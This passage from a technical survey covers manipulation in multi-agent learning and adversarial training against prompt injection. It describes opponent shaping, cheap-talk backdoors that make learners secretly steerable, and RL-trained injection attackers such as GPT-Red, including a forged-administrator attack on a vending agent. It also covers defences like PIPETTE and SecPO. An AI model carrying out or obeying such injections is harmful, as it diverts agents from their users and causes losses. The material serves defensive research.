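The first experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. When a strategic opponent replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because the opponent defected while getting the learner to cooperate. The opponent's score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2051. In a random zero-sum game, its score rose from 0.4465 to 0.5340.

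The same planning can help the learners. When one strategic player shared the goals of two Q-learners, all three players' scores rose from 0.1593 to 0.2396. When its goals opposed theirs, the learners' scores fell from 0.1470 to 0.0810. Arslantas and colleagues present their all-knowing opponent as a benchmark, so a real opponent with less information would probably gain less.

### Learners that shape other learners

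An opponent can also learn to steer. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and a well-known early method is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to reduce its loss L₁ against the other player's current parameters θ₂. A LOLA learner instead reduces the loss it expects after the other player's next update:

$$\text{ordinary: } L_1(\theta_1,\, \theta_2) \qquad\qquad \text{LOLA: } L_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} L_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big)$$

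The subtracted term is the other player's learning step, of size η. It depends on θ₁, so the LOLA learner can account for how its own behaviour changes what the other player learns.

LOLA can exploit an ordinary learner, but two LOLA learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma arrive at tit-for-tat, cooperating when the other cooperates and defecting when it defects. Two ordinary learners end up defecting. *COLA* (2022) calls the method "arrogant" because each LOLA learner assumes the other is an ordinary learner and doesn't account for the other shaping it in return.

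LOLA needs the other player's parameters or a model of them. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested a method for language models that needs only the record of play. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with about two billion parameters. They played games with two possible moves, in blocks of 20 rounds. One player, the naive learner, saw the latest moves and updated its parameters after every block. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five blocks, with a reward based on its total score over all five. Its training therefore favoured behaviour that raised its score by influencing the naive learner's updates.

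After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round over several training runs.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (one player wins if the coins match, the other if they differ) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken (going straight beats swerving, but two who go straight crash) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
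| Stag hunt (the best result needs both to hunt the stag) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper quickly cut its cooperation, held it for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it to zero. A naive learner given a similar summary of past play didn't gain the same advantage, so the extra information alone doesn't explain it.

The heavy losses at matching pennies don't contradict Deng and colleagues' theorem about games with constant total payoffs, because neither the language model nor the Q-learner had a no-regret guarantee.

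In the stag hunt, shaping helped both sides. Two naive learners settled on the safer option with the lower payoff in 90% of runs, whereas every run with a shaper reached the best outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma where Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation, the naive learner's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. Whether shaping does harm depends largely on what the shaper is rewarded for. The experiments used one small model that couldn't communicate with its opponent. The attack also requires a victim that trains on its encounters, so it doesn't work on a frozen chatbot.

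### Steering through irrelevant observations

An attacker may not need to take part in the game. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary that can only add a few numbers to what a learner observes. The numbers have no bearing on the task, like an advertising screen in view of a self-driving car. The adversary can't hide anything from the learner, change the rewards, or see the learner's actions or parameters. It must also send the same message every time the same situation occurs, throughout the learner's training.

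To find damaging messages, the researchers repeatedly trained learners from scratch and adjusted the adversary after each batch based on how the learners performed. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they trained about 8.4 million learners in two hours on four graphics processors.

The adversary's messages made learners do much worse during training on the pole task and three others. The damage came from the way neural networks share parameters between situations. The messages made what a learner picked up early in an attempt interfere with what it needed later. Lu and colleagues prove that a learner is immune if it stores a separate entry for every situation and starts with no preference between messages. When they rewarded the message-sender for helping, learners improved faster than usual.

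They also used messages during training to make the learner secretly controllable. After training, a second adversary could steer the learner by changing the message, for example by making a simulated robot arm reach for the adversary's target instead of its own. The second adversary did this almost as well as a program trained to reach the target directly, even though the adversary had never practised on that learner.

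An adversary that trained alongside a single learner had much less success because the learner came to ignore its messages. The adversary could change its messages during training, but it optimised against the learner's current behaviour and didn't plan for how the learner would develop.

### Changing the learner, and what it costs

Hartline describes a standard way to obtain low swap regret, which is to run one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each available action and combine their advice. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and n rounds, the upper limits on average regret are:

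$$\text{ordinary regret: } 2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{swap regret: } 2h\sqrt{\frac{k \ln k}{n}}$$

A learner with k options needs k times as many rounds to reach the same limit, so a program choosing among 50 prices would need 50 times as many. Even then, the opponent's advantage over V can shrink very slowly in some games. Games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions than low swap regret.

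The change can also make the opponent's job easier. An opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs must first discover which mix of moves to commit to. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against a learner with no swap regret, which is easier to study because it responds consistently.

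*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) presents algorithms for groups of learners. They keep each learner's ordinary regret low whatever the others do, but they protect the group from manipulation only if all its members coordinate.

For irrelevant observations, Lu and colleagues suggest a different remedy, which is to remove any input that outsiders might control. Someone who knows the task well must identify those inputs. Automatic filters may miss them, because the adversary's messages vary with the situation and so carry real information about it.

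Engineers can also limit how far a learner adapts. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, tested this on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". Two programs controlled different parts of each robot's body, and one tried to move the robot forward while the other tried to move it back. The forward program adapted to an unfamiliar opponent after watching ten episodes, while a second opponent trained to exploit the changes.

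In the restrained version, the program trained against a model of the new opponent. This model had to fit the opponent's observed moves while staying close to a group of five opponents from earlier training. The scores below use a scale on which training directly against the new opponent gives 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, and training only against the earlier group gives the reverse.

| Method | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
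|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained model of the new opponent | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Model held close to earlier opponents | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The restraint removed about a quarter of the benefit of adapting and most of the added exploitability. However, Shen and How chose the restraint's strength using results against the same two opponents, so the method might do less well against a new one. Freezing the learner would stop an opponent from shaping it, but would remove all the benefit of adapting and leave existing weaknesses in place.

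## Choosing the opponent and building the attacker

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against attacks that resemble the ones it trains on. Engineers therefore have to decide which opponent to defend against, then find people or programs that can attack as that opponent would. If they assume too weak an opponent, real attackers will get past the trained model, but training against an all-powerful one reduces the model's accuracy in order to resist attacks that nobody can carry out or wants to.

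### Goals, access and attempts

People who attack agents usually have a specific goal, such as a payment to a particular account. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out that this makes prompt injection different from jailbreaking. A jailbreak can work by making the model more willing to comply, but an injection has to make the agent call the right tool with the right details.

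A stranger can write the body of an email but can't change the mail program. If the attacker used in training could do both, it would earn rewards for attacks that no stranger could carry out, and the defender would waste training on resisting them.

It matters less if the training attacker has more information than a real one. Chen and colleagues' attacker, AutoInject, requires feedback on whether the agent carried out the injected action, which a thief can often check by looking at their own account. It can also use feedback on whether the agent finished the user's task, which a developer testing its own agent has but outsiders rarely do. When AutoInject used both signals against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, the agent completed 90.2% of the users' tasks, compared with 80.4% without an attack. The 90.2% figure is inflated because AutoInject could try up to 260 texts per case and searched for one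 that served both aims. Still, users whose tasks get done have little reason to suspect an attack.

The threat model should also limit the number of attempts. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The attacker hijacked GPT-5-nano in 24% of cases with one attempt and in 38% with ten.

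### The worst case or a likely motive

An engineer who knows something about the opponent's motives can use that knowledge when building the attacker. This idea comes from strategic classification, a field that studies people who change their details to get a favourable decision, as in a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In a typical example, loan applicants all want approval, and each change they make takes money or effort. Those who deserve a loan want the same decision as the lender, so only the others work against the classifier.

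Ehrenberg and colleagues extend the idea to image classifiers with many labels. They write u(y, ŷ) for what the opponent gains when the model f assigns the label ŷ to an input whose correct label is y. The opponent picks the allowed change that earns it the most, and the engineer trains against the most damaging opponent in a set U of plausible ones:

$$\delta_u = \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; u\big(y,\, f(x+\delta)\big) \qquad\qquad \min_{\theta}\; \max_{u \in U}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta,\, x+\delta_u,\, y)\,\big]$$

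Training with U is the same as training for the worst case if U contains every possible opponent, and the same as naive training if U contains only an opponent who never gains anything. The engineer can choose any U in between.

Ehrenberg and colleagues measured how much excess caution lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10. A naively trained network classified 93.1% of clean pictures correctly and an adversarially trained one 79.8%, a loss of 13.3 percentage points if no attacker ever appears. Ordinary adversarial training is also too cautious against an attacker with narrow aims. When the opponent gained from only one particular wrong label for each class, training against that opponent beat ordinary adversarial training by at least 6 points on average, and by up to 10 against the easiest opponents.

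Exact knowledge of this kind is rare, so they also tried a less specific assumption. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and they assumed that the opponent gains only when a network confuses an animal with a vehicle, such as a dog with a truck. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each network classified correctly.

| Opponent assumed in training | No attack | Attacks that swap animals and vehicles | Attacks that cause any error |
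|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gains only from swapping animals and vehicles | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Gains from any error | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Correctly guessing which errors the opponent wants improves accuracy by 5 or 6 points, both with and without an attack. A wrong guess lowers accuracy by 12 points against an opponent who is satisfied with any error. The benefit is smaller when the opponent wants the model to confuse things of the same kind, such as a dog and a cat. Training for that opponent raised accuracy under its attacks only from 49.6% to 52.5%, and slightly lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Attackers can make a model mistake a dog for a cat more easily than for a truck, so ordinary adversarial training already consists mostly of practice against such confusions.

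An engineer can hedge against guessing the wrong opponent by training mostly against the expected one and sometimes against others. In Ehrenberg and colleagues' tests, this reduced the harm from a wrong guess, but against the most damaging unexpected opponent it still protected less well than ordinary adversarial training.

Developers who train agents against prompt injection usually give the attacker used in training a list of goals, such as stealing data or deleting files. The list is in effect a guess at what real attackers want, and developers run the same risk if a real attacker wants something else.

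### Four sources of attacks

Once engineers have settled on an opponent, they need a supply of attacks. There are four main sources.

| Source | Access needed | Cost | Reliability against agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, which show how each small change affects the loss | The model's parameters | Low for images, high for text | Weak |
| Search by a language model | Ability to send attacks and see the results | Up to hundreds of attempts for every new case | Good on undefended models, uneven on hardened ones |
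| Reinforcement learning, in which an attacker model improves by trial, error and reward | Ability to send attacks and learn whether they worked | A long training run, after which new attacks can be cheap | Highest in recent tests, but the attacker tends to repeat itself |
| People | The same access as a user or outsider | Skilled labour | Inventive, but too slow to fill a large training set |

Gradient attacks are standard for images but suit agents badly, partly because an agent alternates between writing text and using tools, and nobody can calculate a gradient through an ordinary tool. Also, the best-known gradient attack on text makes the model more likely to begin its answer agreeably, which doesn't ensure that it makes the tool call the attacker wants. When Chen and colleagues compared attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, a plain instruction succeeded in 11.2% of cases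 and the gradient attack in 23.0%. Two kinds of search reached 36.6% and 40.0%, and AutoInject, which uses reinforcement learning, reached 42.5%.

The 36.6% came from Tree of Attacks with Pruning. In this method, one language model writes several versions of an attack, another judges how close each came to working, and the program drops the worst and rewrites the rest. The 40.0% came from an evolutionary search, which keeps a varied pool of attacks and makes new versions from them. Nasr and colleagues used this kind of search as one of their methods for breaking 12 published defences. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed both types of search about 250 attempts per case. That is feasible for a test of 40 cases, but they consider it impractical for producing thousands of training attacks.

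Reinforcement learning puts the cost at the start. The attacker model writes a group of attacks, tries them, and becomes more likely to write the kind that worked. A common algorithm scores each attack against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is 1 if attack i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these values across the group. A positive score makes similar attacks more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If one attack in ten succeeds, that attack scores 3 and each failure scores −0.33. If all ten fail, they all score zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

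Against a well-defended model, nearly every group of attempts fails completely. When an attack does occasionally succeed, training reinforces its wording, and the attacker may start repeating itself before it has found anything that works widely. Three recent attackers address this differently. RL-Hammer trains against a defended and an undefended model together, so that the undefended one provides early successes. AutoInject uses another language model to judge whether a new attack looks more promising than the best one so far, which provides a graded reward even when both fail. PISmith adds a bonus for varied output whenever the attacker becomes repetitive, and gives rare successes up to about five times their normal weight.

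Yin and colleagues tested such methods on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, fixed attack texts succeeded 4% to 7% of the time, searches 11% to 21%, and plain reinforcement learning 5%. RL-Hammer reached 48% and PISmith 87%, although PISmith had trained on just 100 examples from one benchmark. Removing PISmith's bonus for variety cut its rate to 9%, and removing the extra weight on successes cut it to 57%. Reinforcement learning therefore produces strong attacks only if engineers solve the problem of rare rewards.

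An attacker trained on one model may also do poorly on another. Chen and colleagues trained AutoInject and RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano and reused the results on other models, with a single injected goal across 16 banking tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoInject succeeded 45.0% of the time and RL-Hammer 22.9%. On two of Google's Gemini models, neither method succeeded more than 2.5% of the time.

Human attackers are still useful because they can think of situations that no one has programmed. However, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) argues that collections of human attacks are too small for training, because a model soon overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

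### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own systems to find their failures. Its training started from the parameters of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run of its kind. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's earlier automated red-teaming of its browser agent, which was also based on reinforcement learning.

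Each round of training goes through these steps:

1. The training program picks an ordinary agent task, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code, and picks a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a goal for the attack and the place where the attack will go. GPT-Red may change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files, such as downloaded market reports. It can't change privileged files, such as the one that holds the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the place it will attack.
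3. GPT-Red writes an attack and tries it on the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, often with the probabilities the defender gave to each token, and comments from models acting as judges. It can revise the attack and try again a limited number of times before submitting a final version.
4. Conventional programs and language models check that the final attack obeys the rules, for instance that it has the format and length of a real tool response. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
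5. The program inserts the attack into the defender's task, and the defender carries on from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task. Both models then update their parameters.

The defender's reward depends partly on completing the user's task, because otherwise the model could learn to resist every attack by stopping work at the first odd sentence.

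The validity checks matter because an attacker trained with reinforcement learning exploits any loophole in the rules. GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, where the checks reject any request that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. Some loopholes are hard to close. In one exercise, the defender was told not to use symbols or pictograms. An attacker model asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Training a defender on such attacks would teach it to avoid Chinese, which has nothing to do with security.

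Wallace and colleagues measured how much repeated queries help an untrained attacker. The attacker either made independent guesses or saw the result of each attempt before writing the next, with the same number of attempts in both cases. It succeeded more often when it saw the results, and this advantage grew with the number of attempts.

During training, GPT-Red's predecessors in these experiments would find a new kind of attack, the defender would learn to resist it, and the attack success rate would fall until the attacker found another. The first attacks were crude orders to ignore earlier instructions, and text that imitated the defender's own reasoning came much later. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed one.

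Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by matching attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender, early or late, so the attacker wasn't simply losing old skills as it gained new ones. The test covers only defenders from the same training run, and a defender trained in some other way might still reveal a weakness in the attacker.

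In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one successful strategy and stopped looking for others, a problem known as mode collapse. The remedy was to train it against defenders with different strengths, so that it had to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks written for one often failed on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had tailored its attacks to each defender.

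The comparison with people used scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did best. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-Red* (2026) reports success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people. Part of that lead comes from repeated queries, since they also helped GPT-5.5. The scenarios and goals were also given in advance, so the comparison doesn't measure how well either side can think up new ones. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

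They also tried GPT-Red on a working business, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had supplied for OpenAI's office. Its agent did much the same job as the one in Anthropic's Project Vend. GPT-Red had three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the agent to order something worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three after practising on a simulation. The attack on the real machine used forged details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator, much like the forged data in Choi and colleagues' experiments. GPT-Red was given the simulation and a description of the system. An outsider would have to build these or do without them. But the test shows that an attacker trained on benchmark-like tasks can cause real losses in a setting it hasn't seen.

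OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resists prompt injection much better than its predecessors. GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so its attacks in those areas are likely to be less useful for adversarial training.

### When the attacker repeats itself

He et al. tested whether the attacker with the highest success rate produces the best training data. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small models on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and saved every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

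They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each set of attacks, using either reinforcement learning or imitation, in which the model learns to act under attack as it would have acted without one. Finally, they tested the trained models on 40 cases from AgentDojo with three attacks they had not used in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. Its last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

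| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In the first row, the attacker that had been twice as successful produced a much less robust defender. PISmith's data also did worse in two of the other three rows. But there were only 40 test cases, so each case equals 2.5 points. The differences in the other three rows are one or two cases each, and the gap in the first row is only eight. The results are good evidence that a high success rate in training doesn't guarantee a robust defender, but they don't show that a high rate does harm. PIPETTE's attacker had the highest success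 rate against both models, and its attacks produced the most robust defender in every row.

He et al. attribute this problem to mode collapse. An attacker that applies one working trick to 300 tasks scores 300 successes but reveals only one weakness. Existing safeguards are poorly targeted. RL-Hammer can reward attacks for differing in wording, but its developers found that the attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's bonus for variety shrinks once the attacker begins to succeed, which is when the incentive to repeat a trick is strongest.

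PIPETTE instead rewards new strategies. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program converts these descriptions into lists of numbers and looks for a small set of components that can be combined to reproduce them. The result is a dictionary of known strategies. When the attacker produces a new attack, the program finds the entries that match it best, and another language model judges how fully they explain it. The extra reward is:

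$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

Here, s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E runs from 0, for an attack the dictionary can't explain, to 1, for one it explains completely. A successful rewording of an old trick gets almost no bonus. A failed attack gets none, however original it is, which stops the attacker from producing nonsense for the sake of novelty. The program rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't gain by returning to a strategy it used earlier.

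To check whether this widened the range of strategies, He and colleagues built dictionaries from each attacker's successes and measured how well those dictionaries explained a separate family of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or fell after an early stage, and PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60. The results support their explanation, but the test uses the same kind of score that PIPETTE's attacker was trained to influence. Nobody has checked the judging model's ratings against human ones, and the three sets of attacks differed in size and in how they were sampled. He and colleagues therefore don't claim that narrow strategies are the only cause of the gap.

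The full PIPETTE method also changes how the defender trains. The table below shows how often the evolutionary search broke each model, again out of 40 cases.

| Model | Before PIPETTE | After PIPETTE | Rival trained defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | None tested |

Without an attack, the models did nearly as well on tasks as before, or slightly better. Under attack, the Qwen model completed 90.0% of users' tasks, down from 97.5%. The search used a small, 4-billion-parameter attacker model, so a stronger attacker or a larger budget might produce more successful attacks.

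The same team developed a closely related method called RETA, described in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They first found a similar failure when they added RL-Hammer's attacks to a defender's training data, because the attacks clustered around two patterns. This mode collapse limited the benefit of training and made it uneven. The average success rate across all the unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the evolutionary search's rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%, but one unfamiliar family's rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

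Like PIPETTE, RETA uses a dictionary of strategies to reward novelty, but its dictionary starts with strategies from known attack texts rather than the attacker's own successes. To test the reward, the researchers divided the attacker's training into phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, an unfamiliar attack succeeded in 20.0% of cases after the first phase and 25.0% after the last. With the reward, the rate fell from 50.0% to 20.0%. The trend favors the reward, but much of the improvement comes from the high starting rate, and the two versions finished only 5 points apart.

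With its full defender training, RETA kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10% on AgentDojo, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested. PIPETTE's main tests used only two adaptive attacks but covered larger models. PIPETTE gives the defender feedback on individual tokens, while RETA scores whole attempts at a task. These differences make it hard to tell from the headline figures which method is better.

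Unlike GPT-Red, both methods attack a frozen copy of the original model and then train the defender once on the results. This is simpler and uses less compute than training both sides together, but it can't find weaknesses that appear only after the defender has changed, as they did in Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner. A second round might be hard to run, however, since He and colleagues suspect that attacks on a hardened model would succeed too rarely for a new attacker to learn from them.

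## Training the model against the attacks

Once engineers have an attacker, they train the model on its attacks. The standard procedure, which Mądry and colleagues developed for images, uses two nested loops to solve the inner and outer problems of their formula. The inner loop searches for attacks, and the outer loop updates the model's parameters. Methods for language models keep both loops but have to replace nearly every step inside them.

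### The two loops

For images, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Move each picture to a random point within S, the set of allowed changes.
3. Calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the current model's loss, and move every pixel one small step in the direction that raises it.
4. If a pixel is now further from its original value than S allows, put it back at the limit.
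5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures.
7. Take the next batch and start a new search against the adjusted model.

In symbols, the inner and outer steps are:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big) \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^{T}, y)$$

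Here α is the size of an inner step, Π puts pixels back within the limit, T is the number of inner steps and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. For colour photographs, they used 7 steps of 2 with a limit of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the limit, so the search can reach the edge of S and keep moving along it.

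A classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies them by weights of 1 and 4, adds the results, and labels a picture "cat" if the total is positive. The loss for a picture of a cat is ln(1 + e^−total). One such picture has inputs of 1.0 and 0.1. The opponent may change each input by up to 0.3 and moves in steps of 0.2. To keep the example short, the opponent starts from the unaltered picture.

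| Stage of the search | Inputs | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 1.0 and 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| After the first step | 0.8 and −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| After the second step, beyond the limit | 0.6 and −0.3 | −0.6 | 1.04 |
| Put back at the limit | 0.7 and −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.74 |

The classifier now misclassifies the picture. In the outer step, each weight changes by the product of the learning rate, the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, and its input. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a probability of 0.525, the first weight rises by 0.18 to 1.18 and the second falls by 0.05 to 3.95. The attacked picture's total is now +0.04, so the classifier labels it correctly.

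Naive training would have used the original picture, where the probability of the wrong answer is 0.198. It would have raised both weights, to 1.10 and 4.01, and the attacked picture would still have been misclassified, with a total of −0.03. Naive training increases the classifier's reliance on the second input, a fragile feature of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, while adversarial training reduces that reliance.

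For this classifier, a single step of 0.3 would have found the same attack, because the damaging direction never changes. In a deep network, that direction changes as the attack alters the picture, so the search takes many small steps.

Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, supports the outer step. If the inner search finds the worst allowed input, then changing the parameters to reduce the loss on that input also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has sharp corners and the search only comes close to the worst input. Even so, the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on individual pictures, and it ended in many different places but at similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that no other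 gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that resists this one should resist the others, though not necessarily attacks that work differently.

### Why old attacks stop working

Suppose the engineers saved the attacked picture above and trained on it repeatedly. Because its second input is −0.2, every update would push the second weight down, and the weight would eventually fall below zero. The classifier would then treat a low second input as evidence of a cat, so an opponent could fool it by raising that input instead. Training on the saved attack would only have moved the weakness. If the engineers searched for a new attack at that point, they would find one that raises the input, and training on it would push the weight back up.

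Mądry and colleagues' results on colour photographs show how quickly attacks become outdated. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Seven-step attacks built on a copy trained without adversarial examples reduced its accuracy only to 86.0%, so further training on those attacks would have improved the network very little. Accuracy fell to 64.2% when the attacks were built on a separate adversarially trained copy, and to 50.0% when they were built on the network itself.

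Even freshly generated attacks can be too weak. Training on the one-step attack failed for large changes because the attack produces such a narrow range of pictures that a network can just learn to recognise them.

### What changes with text

Gradient attacks are slow on text, which has no equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different group from AutoInject's, estimate that the fastest such attacks take about one minute per example on a graphics processor. Attacking each of their 19,157 training examples once would take a single processor about 13 days.

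Defining the loss is also harder. A picture of a cat has one correct label, but a request has many acceptable answers, so engineers need people or other models to judge the responses. Training must also reward the model for doing the user's task, as with GPT-Red's defenders, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used people both to create the attacks and to judge the results. The team, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to prepare for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in for such a system, they had one language model continue short stories and trained a second as a filter to block any continuation in which a character was injured.

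The filter went through three rounds of attack. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter would miss. GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce thousands more examples. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the filter and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new filter on all the examples collected so far.

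A conventional test on ordinary stories showed no improvement from the first filter to the last. Each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 continuations. But the average time a contractor needed to defeat the filter rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool, and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

The improvement was still small for a system that must never fail, since a contractor with the right tool could get an injury past the last filter in less than half an hour. The injuries that got through tended to be milder or only implied, but the researchers, using different tricks from the contractors, still got explicit injuries past it. Attacks on the last filter worked almost as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

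Ziegler and colleagues also tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. Later researchers succeeded with GPT-Red and its rivals. Others avoided searching through words by attacking the model's internal representations. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and transforms these numbers layer by layer. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the numbers directly, so gradient steps work much as they do on pixels. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues used this method to make language models more resistant to persistent harmful behaviour, and Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues used a related method to reduce the computation needed to train against jailbreaks.

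However, a change to the internal numbers may not correspond to any text an attacker could write, so a model might learn to resist impossible attacks while remaining vulnerable to real ones. Chen and colleagues tried attacking the numbers that represent the input tokens to train against prompt injection, found it ineffective, and went back to attacks written in words.

### Preference pairs and a better reference point

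SecPO builds on two earlier defences. The first, StruQ, puts untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, in a separate type of message and trains the model to follow only instructions from outside it. The software that assembles the input keeps the untrusted material inside its message, but an attacker can still include imitations of the markers that separate messages.

The second, Meta-SecAlign, keeps the separate message and trains the model on preference pairs, each consisting of a good and a bad response to the same attacked input. A program makes each pair in four steps:

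1. It takes an ordinary request and the data that goes with it, such as a product review to summarise.
2. It inserts an unrelated instruction into the data, which gives the attacked input.
3. It runs the undefended model on the original request and data, and saves the answer as the good response.
4. It runs the undefended model on the inserted instruction alone, and saves the answer as the bad response.

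No person needs to label anything. Training then makes the model more likely to give the good response to the attacked input and less likely to give the bad one.

Meta-SecAlign does this with a common loss function called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The formula is simplest in terms of a model's preference gap G, the logarithm of the good response's probability minus that of the bad response's. In the first line below, G_θ is the gap of the model in training and G_0 that of the undefended model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1:

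$$\text{DPO:}\qquad -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_\theta(x_{\text{attacked}}) - G_0(x_{\text{attacked}})\,]\big)$$

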